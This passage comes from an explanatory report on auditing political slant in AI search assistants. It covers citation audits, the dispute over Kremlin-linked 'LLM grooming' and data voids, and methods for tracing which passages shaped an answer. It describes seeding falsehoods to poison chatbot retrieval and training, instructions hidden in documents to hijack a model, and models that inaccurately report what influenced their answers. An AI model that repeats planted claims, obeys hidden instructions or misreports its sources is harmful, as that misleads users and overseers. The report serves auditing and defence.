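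To study the product itself, the auditor can run searches on a different engine and compare the results with the product's citations. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, did this for 3,861 answers that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about American and Japanese political parties. Because the companies don't disclose which search engines the models use, they used the top ten results from Brave Search. They classified pages by type of publisher, such as the party's official website, but the same comparison would work for political slant.

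When the question was about the Republican Party, only 0.9% of Claude's citations went to the party's own websites. The share in the search results differed from the share in the citations by 0.3 percentage points on average, so the party's pages seem to have been missing before Claude chose what to cite. Mochizuki and Noguchi suggest that Claude and Gemini may write queries that fail to find such pages. They also suggest that governing parties attract so much coverage that it crowds out their own pages. Running neutral queries on the same search engine would help to decide between these explanations.

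For GPT-5, the same two shares differed by 22.4 points. GPT-5 may choose its sources more actively, or its real search engine may return different pages than Brave does. Because either could explain the gap, a mismatch with a substitute engine is hard to interpret.

### What 366,000 citations can show

Yang's own study had no substitute search results for comparison. It used data from AI Search Arena, a website where people ask two AI search systems the same question and choose the better answer. Between March and May 2025, 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity produced 366,087 citations there, 9% of them to news outlets.

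Yang scored each outlet by whether registered Democrats or registered Republicans shared its links on Twitter. The last column below applies the slant score to the resulting shares:

| Provider | Left-leaning share of news citations | Right-leaning share | Slant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | -0.26 |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | -0.22 |
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | -0.14 |

Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. However, the measure describes an outlet's American audience, not the slant of the cited article, and it gives some outlets odd labels. Of the 20 news sites that OpenAI's models cited most, the five classed as left-leaning were The Atlantic, Spain's El País, France's Le Monde, the Russian business site RBC and Know Your Meme, a site that explains internet jokes. Citing the last four is probably weak evidence of a model's position in American politics.

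The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem. Suppose that 26% of the news pages relevant to users' questions came from left-leaning outlets and 1% from right-leaning ones. Google's models would be citing the two sides almost exactly in proportion to what was available. If each side supplied 15%, the same citations would show strong selection in favour of left-leaning outlets. Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, so the mix of relevant outlets may have had little to do with politics.

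Yang adjusted for the topic and wording of the questions and concluded that the pattern came mainly from the AI systems. But those adjustments don't account for what publishers had written, and Yang acknowledges that the study can't identify which part of a system caused the pattern.

The differences between providers are stronger evidence. They remained after the adjustments, and all three companies' systems could draw on the same web, so a shortage of right-leaning coverage can't by itself explain why Google's models cited left-leaning outlets nearly twice as often as OpenAI's did. Models from the same company also cited very similar outlets, which could be due to a shared search engine, similar training or both.

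Users' preferences are unlikely to expose the problem. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, the outlets' leaning had no significant effect on which answer people preferred.

### Audits that include a baseline

Minici and colleagues audited three models against a Google News baseline, repeating the searches daily for a week in May 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o-Mini both gave more space to right-leaning outlets than Google News did.

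The result for GPT-4o-Mini and Yang's finding that OpenAI's models lean left can both be true, because the two studies used different zero points. Yang's zero is an outlet whose links Democrats and Republicans share equally. The other study's zero is Google News, which earlier audits found to be left of centre, so a system could be to the right of Google News and still lean left on Yang's scale.

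Part of the shift to the right may also come from the models citing fewer left-leaning outlets. Google News gave the New York Times and the Guardian more prominence than the models did. Claude gave more space to official and campaigning organisations, including the White House, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. The models may have found the newspapers in their search results but not cited them, or their search tools may not have returned them, for instance because a publisher had blocked an AI company's web crawler. A record of the search results would show which happened.

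Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used several baselines in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections*. Before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, they sent neutral queries such as "European elections 2024" to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. They put similar questions to two chatbots, Copilot with web access and ChatGPT without it. They then counted which parties, politicians and political issues appeared in the headlines, links and answers.

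Across five European countries, the radical right's share of mentions on Google was 30 percentage points higher than its share in the polls and 17 points higher than its share of press coverage. About 13 of the 30 points were therefore already present in the press, and the other 17 arose somewhere between that coverage and the search results. An auditor who compared Google only with the polls would have attributed all 30 points to Google. These figures measure attention rather than support, because a headline attacking a party counts the same as one praising it.

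The chatbots' results are harder to interpret. ChatGPT also mentioned the European radical right more than the polls would predict, but not more than the press did. In the US, Copilot's mix of political issues closely resembled that of Bing, which Microsoft also owns. Copilot could have gotten that mix from its search results. But Copilot and ChatGPT differ in more than web access, and the researchers collected only about 200 chatbot answers, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of search.

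### The dispute over Kremlin-linked sites

A public dispute began in 2025 over why chatbots retrieve certain sources. It concerned the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported the results in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The company used three prompts for each claim: a straightforward question, a prompt worded as if the claim were true, and a prompt meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation.

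The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of the 450 answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding search results and web crawlers to influence chatbots. It also warned of "LLM grooming", which means planting falsehoods where AI companies will collect them as training data.

Some evidence suggests that the network intended to influence AI models. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there that promoting Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But this evidence doesn't show that the network caused the false answers. Of the 450 answers, about 151 repeated a false claim and only 56 linked to one of the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Two of the chatbots never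 cited sources, which may explain some of the missing links. The other false answers without links could have come from other websites, training or the wording of the prompts.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower figures. The researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, four times in each place. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to the Pravda network. Most of the answers that linked to the network treated the claim as unverified or connected it to disinformation.

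The links came from particular kinds of question:

| Claims in the questions | Example | Answers | Answers linking to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" | 96 | 0 |
| From NewsGuard's test | "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure, found in the network's stories | "Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile?" | 160 | 20 |

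Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce links to these sources in answers to all kinds of questions. They instead blame data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage. If no reputable outlet has written about NATO generals dying in Sumy, a search for the story returns whatever pages mention it.

### Why the two figures differ

The prompts probably explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim was true or tried to elicit it. For example, NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions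 and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. The wording of a question can therefore more than double how often chatbots cite these sources, but these figures don't show how much it changes the rate of false answers.

The two studies also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also tested different sets of chatbots and claims, so neither percentage is a general rate of false answers.

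### How strong is the case for data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues inferred from the claims' obscurity that reliable coverage was scarce, but they didn't count the reliable pages on each claim. Their obscure questions also closely matched the details of Pravda stories, so a search engine might have ranked those stories highly even if better sources existed. A more direct test would include equally obscure subjects with good coverage and ask each question in several wordings.

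The data-void explanation also fits the links to the network better than it fits the false answers. Copilot produced nearly all the links, but Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four answers used a link to the network to support a false claim. The evidence is also more limited than a sample of 416 answers suggests, because the answers came from 13 questions and most chatbots answered almost identically each time. The researchers call the study preliminary.

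Data voids and deliberate seeding can also work together, because a person who invents a story creates a subject that no reliable source has covered. Sadeghi (2025), who co-wrote NewsGuard's report, gives an example in *AI and Data Voids*. Russian state media spread a story about Jepp Hansen, a Danish fighter pilot who supposedly died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Hansen didn't exist, so newspapers had no reason to write about him before the story spread. Several chatbots then repeated it. Sadeghi also found that all but one of the leading chatbots correctly described the massacre in Bucha, which had been heavily reported.

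Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network republishes stories whether or not Western media cover them, which doesn't look like an effort to target gaps in coverage. That is a reasonable argument about the network's strategy, but the people who invent the stories may still exploit those gaps.

More recent results also suggest that the rate depends heavily on the subject. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen for their lack of mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes a larger audit that found much less Kremlin propaganda than earlier studies had, especially in answers to general questions about Ukraine.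 Both results are plausible, because GDI deliberately looked for subjects the models handle badly, and most users' questions probably aren't about those subjects.

Counting links to known propaganda sites can also miss much of the propaganda a model retrieves. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) used trained coders to label 2,183 search results in nine languages. A list of propaganda outlets missed most of the pages that supported a Russian propaganda narrative, partly because mainstream sites carried such content too. Similarly, Sadeghi found in May 2025 that some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network but repeated its claims from other sites. An auditor should therefore score the content of the pages as well as identify their publishers.

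### An experiment to separate training from retrieval

Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues could tell whether the false answers came from training or retrieval, because they didn't control when the chatbots searched. Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix that each chatbot determined whether to use the web. An answer without links might come from training or from a page the chatbot retrieved but didn't cite. Even an answer with a link might repeat something the model learned in training.

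A better experiment would use saved search results and a model whose search the auditor controls. Half of the false claims would predate the model's training cutoff, and half would have first appeared after it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a set of 30 questions about false narratives that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. These could supply the newer half, but the auditor would have to check that each narrative appeared after the model's cutoff.

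The auditor would then ask about every claim under four conditions. The percentages in this table are invented and show how often the model repeats the claim:

| Condition | Older claims | Newer claims |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | 12% | 4% |
| Search on, results unchanged | 24% | 20% |
| Search on, pages supporting the claim replaced | 12% | 4% |
| Search on, reliable correction added | 5% | 3% |

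With search off, the model can't know the newer claims, so the 4% measures how often it guesses or accepts what the question suggests. The older claims score 8 points higher, which suggests that training accounts for the difference if the two groups of claims are equally plausible. Replacing the supporting pages with irrelevant ones of the same length lowers the rate for newer claims from 20% to 4%, so those pages account for 16 points. Keeping the false pages but adding a reliable correction lowers the rate to 3%. That would support the view that false pages do most harm when nothing contradicts them.

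The experiment couldn't show whether anyone had planted the pages to influence AI. Finding that out requires investigating the people who run the sites. It also couldn't show that the Pravda network in particular had affected training, because the model might have learned the older claims elsewhere. To test that, researchers would need two models that differed only in whether their training data included the network's pages. The model in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose developers filtered the network out, could be one of the two.

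## Tracing one answer to the passages that shaped it

Replacing pages across many questions measures an average effect, but it doesn't show which of ten retrieved articles led to one particular answer. An auditor needs to know that when someone complains about the answer, or when a few pages may cause most of a system's slant. The assistant's list of cited sources doesn't show which articles shaped the answer either.

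### Why a citation doesn't show influence

Suppose the news assistant writes that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and accurately cites a newspaper article that makes this claim. The model might have written the same sentence without the article and cited it only because it supported the claim.

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds passages that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds passages that caused the model to write it. A passage can cause a statement without supporting it. If the model misreads an article about a hiring freeze as a report of layoffs, a search for supporting passages may find nothing, but a test of influence should find the article.

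An auditor of slant needs to measure how much the retrieved passages influenced an answer, because citations can change when the answer barely does. Abolghasemi and colleagues found this when they swapped the authorship labels on documents.

### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest test of influence is leave-one-out removal. The auditor removes one passage and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write its original answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage i as

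log P(answer | question, all passages) - log P(answer | question, all passages except i).

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the auditor can feed it the original answer, without asking for a new one, and add up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the total is -40 with all the passages and -46 without one article, the article scores 6, meaning it made the answer about 400 times as likely (e⁶ ≈ 403). A score near zero means that removing the passage barely changed the answer's probability.

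Removing each of ten passages in turn takes eleven passes through the model, one with all the passages included and one for each removal. This takes a lot of compute when the auditor scores every sentence in a long set of documents.

Removing sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. Removing whole articles mostly avoids this problem, and replacing each one with an irrelevant article of the same length keeps the prompt the same length.

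### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, removes many passages at once. It has three steps:

1. Make random versions of the context, keeping each passage with a probability of one half. For each version, record the probability p of the original answer.
2. Convert each probability to log(p / (1 - p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line, and the converted numbers have no such limits.
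3. Fit a linear model that predicts these numbers from which passages were present. Each passage's weight is its attribution score.

The fit uses LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed 32 random versions of the text to find the two sentences mainly responsible, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 99 passes. The number of versions required grows roughly in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

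The method can also score one sentence of the answer at a time, reusing the same 32 versions, which helps when only the last line of a long answer is slanted. When the researchers hid instructions in a document to hijack the model's response, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

### Using slant as the outcome

The probability of the original answer doesn't measure slant. If the answer opens with the year the US introduced a minimum wage, the article that supplied the date will get a high score, because removing the article makes the original wording less likely. But removing it leaves the slant unchanged, since the date favours neither side.

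The auditor can keep the random versions and replace the outcome. For each version of the context, the system writes several new answers, and the auditor calculates their slant score, S. The auditor then fits

S ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ... + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is 1 if passage i was present and 0 if it wasn't. The weight wᵢ estimates how far passage i moved the slant, and its sign gives the direction. The intercept b estimates the slant with no passages.

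Having the model write new answers also captures indirect influence. Suppose an article leads the model to write that the raise would eliminate jobs, and the model then concludes that lawmakers should wait. If the auditor removes the article but keeps the sentence about jobs, the conclusion's score may not change, because the conclusion follows from that sentence. If the model rewrites the whole answer without the article, both sentences can change.

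The disadvantage is that one question takes 128 answers, four for each of the 32 versions, and all of them need labels. A less laborious option is to write two fixed answers, one stressing costs and one stressing benefits, and use the difference between their log probabilities as the outcome. This removes the random variation between answers, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, and the two fixed answers may not resemble anything the system would write.

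### When two passages make the same claim

Suppose the assistant reads four passages about the minimum wage. A and B are two newspapers' versions of the same agency report on job losses. C describes higher incomes for low-paid workers, and D is a neutral history of the law. The auditor gets these invented scores:

| Passages in the prompt | Slant score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | +0.40 |
| B, C and D | +0.40 |
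| A, C and D | +0.40 |
| A, B and D | +0.60 |
| A, B and C | +0.40 |
| C and D | -0.40 |
| None | -0.20 |

As in the earlier example of the two rocks and the bottle, removing A changes nothing because B still reports the job losses, and removing B changes nothing because A does. Leave-one-out therefore gives A, B and D a score of 0 and C a score of -0.20. The passages actually moved the answer from -0.20 to +0.40, and removing A and B together shifts it by 0.80. But an auditor who added up the leave-one-out scores would conclude that the passages moved the answer slightly to the left and that its rightward slant came from the model.

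Random removal does better because it sometimes removes both copies. With four passages there are only 16 combinations, so the auditor can run them all. If the job-loss report adds 0.80 whenever at least one copy is present, and C always subtracts 0.20, an ordinary linear fit splits the 0.80 between the two copies, giving A and B a weight of +0.40 each. C gets a weight of -0.20 and D gets 0.

But a linear model can't represent "A or B". The fitted model predicts +0.60 for the full set, where the real score is +0.40, and it is also off by 0.20 on every other combination. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this kind of failure and suggest holding back a few random versions from the fit to check the model's predictions. Large errors on these are a sign that some passages overlap.

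The splitting gets worse with more copies. If five newspapers carried the report and each had a one-half chance of being removed, at least one would nearly always remain. Each copy would get a weight of only 0.05, for a total of 0.25 instead of 0.80. An agency story that runs in ten outlets could completely shape an answer and still get almost no weight.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this loss. They average a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could arrive. With five copies, whichever came first would add 0.80 and the others nothing, so each would get 0.16, which gives the correct total of 0.80. But *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. Ten passages have 1,024 combinations. The paper also points out that documents retrieved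 for the same query tend to overlap, so duplicates are a common problem for an auditor.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four models pages from long documents in which a fact appeared more than once, for instance in a chart and again in the text. When they masked only the place that the benchmark listed as the source, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they masked every copy. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, masking only the listed source would not have shown that the answer depended on the fact. Each of these figures comes from only 25 to 32 questions, but the effect was large in every model.

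They also ran ContextCite on one of the models. When a copy of the listed source was present, that source got about a third of the score it would have received without the copy, while all the copies together got about the full score.

The remedy is to remove all the copies together as one unit. In the four-passage example, the agency report then gets a weight of 0.80 and the fit is exact. Finding the copies is harder. Yuan and colleagues had a model look for other places that stated the same fact, and masking what it found closed 78% of the gap between masking one source and masking them all. Masking every block of text that contained the same number or phrase removed the answers at least as well, but it covered three times as much of the page, much of it unrelated.

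If passages A and B contain the same sentence, removing either or both can't show which one the model used. This seldom matters in an audit of slant, unless the auditor wants to know whether the model relied on a particular publisher. In that case, a name swap is the better test.

### Faster methods

Leave-one-out and ContextCite are too slow to run on every answer a product gives. AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out by reusing calculations for the part of the prompt that stays the same, testing whole paragraphs before sentences, and using a small model in place of a large one from the same family. Together, these changes can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. Testing paragraphs first is reasonable because a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. But it could discard both copies of a duplicated claim at the start, since neither would score highly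 alone.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that identifies influential passages from attention weights, which the model already computes. When a model writes a token, components called attention heads weight the earlier tokens, and a heavily weighted token contributes more to that head's output. Averaging these weights over all the heads identifies influential passages well in some models and badly in others, because many heads do unrelated work. AT2 instead learns how much to count each head's weights. This training happens once per model and uses 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 passes. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single pass. The scores were about as accurate as those from fitting a separate model to each answer, which takes at least 32 passes.

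*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a still newer method that estimates all the leave-one-out scores. The number of passes it needs depends on the precision required, not on the length of the prompt. That guarantee rests on a mathematical assumption about the model's stability, and the researchers tested the method only on a small retrieval task. Because the method estimates leave-one-out scores, it would also miss duplicated passages.

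Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared four methods. One of their tests removes random sets of passages and checks whether a method's scores correctly rank the effects, with 1 for a perfect ranking. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Questions about a Wikipedia article | Questions needing several documents | News summaries |
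|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

On the larger Qwen3 32B, AttriBoT scored within 0.02 of ContextCite on all three tasks. The test favours ContextCite because ContextCite fits its weights to random removals. TracLLM usually did best when Trinh and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked passages were enough to answer a question correctly and whether the model failed without them. None of these scores measures how well a method explains slant, so an auditor who uses a fast method to screen thousands of answers should check some of the results by removing passages and scoring the new answers.

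### Facts the answer leaves out

All of these methods start from what the model wrote, so they can miss slant caused by omission. For example, an answer might report the Congressional Budget Office's figure for job losses but not its figure for poverty. If the poverty figure had no effect on the answer, removing the passage that contains it changes nothing. That passage gets the same score as one on the history of the law, and the auditor has no reason to notice it.

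An auditor looking for omissions has to start from the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) replaces one fact in a document with a plausible alternative and measures how much less likely a fixed summary becomes. In the paper's example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" becomes "nearly two thirds". This change should make a summary that mentions the three quarters less likely, but hardly affect the likelihood of one that leaves the figure out.

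The measure is the summary's average log probability per token given the original source, minus its average given the altered source. Suppose the job-loss answer averages -1.20 with the real report. The average falls to -1.45 when the auditor changes the number of jobs lost, but only to -1.21 when the auditor changes the number of people leaving poverty. The differences of 0.25 and 0.01 suggest that the answer reflects the first figure and omits the second.

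Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that were identical except that one summary in each pair omitted a chosen fact. They averaged over up to three alternatives for each fact and used four models to calculate the probabilities. Given one summary that omitted its fact and one that included it, the method ranked the omission as more suspicious 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method that only compared the texts scored 64%. When the researchers mixed up which alternative went with which summary, the score fell to between 53% and 55%, so the method was responding to the chosen fact.

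The signal came partly from wording, since rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning also made summaries less likely. Subtracting this effect lowered the success rate to between 59% and 62%, no better than comparing the texts. The subtraction adds noise, which may explain part of the drop, but a large share of the original signal probably came from matching words.

Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it. Deletion can therefore detect omissions if the auditor deletes one fact at a time and already knows which facts to check. In a slant audit, the auditor would list the important facts on each side before reading any answers. If the answers omit 14 of 20 facts about benefits and 6 of 20 about costs, the pattern is slanted even if each omission has an innocent explanation. When the facts are clear and the answers are short, a person or a judge model can check which facts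 appear. A test like COVERAGE-TRACE is more useful when an answer alludes to a fact vaguely and readers disagree about whether it counts.

Omissions also help locate the slant. If the poverty figure was retrieved but left out of the answer, the model dropped it while writing, either on its own or because of its instructions. Retrieving many articles about job losses may still have made the omission more likely.

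### Asking the model where its answer came from

Asking the model whether it used the documents would be much easier. *Context or Knowledge* examines how models answer that question. It tested two OLMo models and two Qwen models, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question and then reported whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

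A model could produce such a report by looking back at the document and checking whether it contains the answer. To test this, the researchers edited the model's cache, the internal state it stores as it processes text. After the model had answered, they deleted the document's part of the cache or replaced it with a different document's, leaving the parts for the question and answer unchanged. They then asked the model about the source. None of the reports changed in any of the four models, even though the models could quote the new document when asked.

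The researchers then did the reverse. They took two runs in which the model had answered "Paris", one with a document that supported the answer and one with an irrelevant document. They copied the stored state for the question and answer from one run into the other and left the document in place. Every report now matched the run that the state came from, so the model reported using its own knowledge when it had the supporting document and reported using the document when it had the irrelevant one.

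These models' reports therefore depend on an internal state that formed while they were answering. That makes the reports better than guesses made afterwards by comparing texts, because the stored state could hold a record of what happened. In the two smaller models, pushing the state in the same direction during answering also changed which source the answer came from in 51% to 85% of cases, so the state seems somewhat connected to the choice of source.

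But the experiment doesn't show that the reports are accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which the model had given the expected answer and the expected report. This was sensible for studying the mechanism, but it means the 100% is only the share of reports that followed the transplanted state.

The expected report also differs from what an auditor would mean by influence, which is whether removing the document would change the answer. When the document stated that the capital of France is Paris, the models were expected to report that their answer came from the document. But the same models answered "Paris" without any such document, so removing it would probably have changed nothing. The report may reflect only that a supporting document was available. The paper does not establish whether the stored state records that evidence was available, that it was used, or both, or how reliable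 such reports are in ordinary retrieval, where several long documents overlap.

### Training models to report influence

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) has the model end each response with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none", and tests the accuracy of that line by removing information and asking again. A piece of information counts as influential if the model gives the answer the information points to, but gives that answer at most once in four tries without it. The information counts as non-influential if the model still gives that answer in at least three of four tries without it, or if the model doesn't adopt the answer at all.

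The researchers first tried this on eleven leading models, using a user's suggested answer as the information. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions a model credits and the share of non-influential ones it leaves out. A model that always writes "none" would score 0.50. The best of the eleven scored 0.66. Nine of the eleven credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of cases where it had made no difference.

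The training method, CREDIT, has the model answer each question with and without the information, checks whether the information influenced the answer, and corrects only the last line of the response to match. The model then trains on its own corrected responses. Across four open models, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The trained models failed to mention 6% to 19% of influential suggestions and wrongly credited 12% to 20% of those that had no influence.

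Those scores are less impressive than they look, because a rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion would already score between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule does well because models seldom give the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The harder cases are answers that match the suggestion, where the model may or may not have needed it. On these, three of the trained models improved from between 0.49 and 0.68 to between 0.74 and 0.82, which is still far from reliable.

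One model's score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on long passages written to argue for a wrong answer, which were unlike anything in its training. The trained models scored between 0.75 and 0.79 when the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information. Training only on users' suggestions made a model worse at crediting other sources, and its score on the output of tools such as search fell from 0.72 to 0.53. The models also barely improved at reporting the influence of notes in the system prompt, so a model could learn to be fairly open about the articles it retrieves but fail to mention an operator's instruction that slanted every answer.

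All of these tests used questions with one short answer. A slanted paragraph might draw on six articles in different ways, and nobody has shown that a model can report which of them slanted it. For now, the auditor can use a model's report to decide which passages to remove first, but the evidence has to come from how the answer changes when they are removed. Zhou and colleagues give similar advice for high-stakes uses, and warn that users may take a report of "none" as proof that the answer came from the model's own knowledge.

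### Why a low score doesn't prove that training is responsible

A low attribution score can mean that a passage was irrelevant, or that the model had already learned what the passage contained. It would therefore be the same mistake to conclude that a slanted answer came from training just because no passage seems to have influenced it.

Trinh and colleagues tested whether attribution scores can show which knowledge a model already has from training. They trained models on one collection of cybersecurity texts and held out another, so they knew which material the models had learned. They then paired each question with three passages from each collection and used the scores from four attribution methods to sort the passages into the two groups. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two smaller models, they also tried other cut-offs, and none separated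 the groups.

An auditor should also expect low scores in the earlier case where training and the documents would each produce the job-loss answer on their own. A content swap can distinguish this case from one where the model ignores its documents. If swapping in ten articles about benefits reverses the slant, the documents do affect the answer, despite the low scores.

The slant may also come from something other than the articles or training, such as a line in the system prompt, a loaded question from the user or something the product remembered from an earlier conversation. Any of these could explain the score of -0.20 that remains in the four-passage example when all the passages are removed. Attribution methods usually score only the retrieved passages, so they would miss these other sources. An auditor can treat the instructions and the question as further passages, replacing each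 with a neutral version and scoring the answers again. If the slant still remains, the model itself is the likely source, and the auditor can compare versions of it from different stages of training.

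## Separating pretraining from post-training

With no documents, the news assistant scores -0.60 on the minimum wage. If neither its instructions nor the wording of the questions explains this score, the auditor can find out which part of training does by asking the base model and the finished assistant the same questions with retrieval off.

A few developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at various points during training. OLMo, a family of fully open models, has some of the most complete sets. Recent OLMo models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. If the slant score stayed near -0.10 through supervised fine-tuning and fell to -0.60 during DPO, the auditor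 would look at the DPO data first.

Researchers who have made these comparisons disagree about which stage matters most, partly because a base model's slant is hard to measure.

### Getting a base model to answer

A base model continues text, so it may respond to "Should the minimum wage rise?" by writing four more survey questions. One remedy is to offer two answers, A and B, and read the probability the model gives to each letter as the next token. The auditor can express the preference as log-odds:

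log P(A) - log P(B).

If answer A has a probability of 0.60 and answer B has 0.30, the log-odds are log 2, or about 0.69. They are also 0.69 if the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, but then 97% of the probability is on something other than the two answers, so we learn little from the log-odds about what the model would write. The auditor should always report the sum of the two probabilities, which *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) calls compliance. In that paper's English tests, compliance was at least 0.99 for six of seven base models, but only 0.0004 for the base version of Mistral 7B.

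Formatting can cause low compliance. The chat version of GLM 4, a Chinese model, almost always began its replies with a line break, which left a probability of about 0.00000003 for the two letters. When Bladon and Bent added the line break themselves, compliance rose above 0.9. The chat version of Yi 1.5 often began with an opening bracket. Before the researchers corrected for this, post-training seemed to have moved Yi toward China by 0.25, but the corrected results showed a shift of the same size away from China.

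High compliance doesn't guarantee that the model is responding to the question. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found that one OLMo base model answered "no" all 1,222 times. An auditor can detect this by asking each question in opposite forms. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are +1.2 when the model is asked whether a higher minimum wage would do more good than harm, and +0.8 when it is asked whether the raise would do more harm than good. The model's tendency to say yes regardless of the question is half the sum, 1.0, and its lean toward the raise is half the difference, 0.2.

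Bladon and Bent dropped a DeepSeek model because its base model failed a consistency check. They asked it which of two countries had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. A real preference should reverse the answer, but the base model's answers to the two questions had a correlation of +0.91, so it mostly picked the same country both times.

Haller and colleagues' remedy was to give the model 60 political questions with the answers of a real member of the Swiss parliament, then ask it to predict that member's answer to one more. They repeated this for up to 192 members and measured bias as the average predicted share of "yes" minus the real share. The examples made the models less sensitive to rewording and let base models produce usable answers, although the OLMo model that always answered "no" still did so. Because the examples contain a politician's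 views, the method measures how far the model's answers depart from those politicians' answers, so its zero point differs from that of an ordinary closed-book test.

Another approach is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to whole sentences instead of asking it questions. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, using pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The method works on checkpoints from the first days of training, which often couldn't give a valid answer to a question even after being shown five examples. But these probabilities don't show how an assistant will reply, because it may have learned not to express such associations.

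### Why an inconsistent model looks neutral

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, asked 11 models to respond to 89 political statements and collected 88,110 responses. They used three versions of each statement, including one with the opposite political meaning, and ten ways of asking. In all three open model families they tested (Llama, Falcon and Mistral), the base models scored near the centre and the instruction-tuned versions scored to the left.

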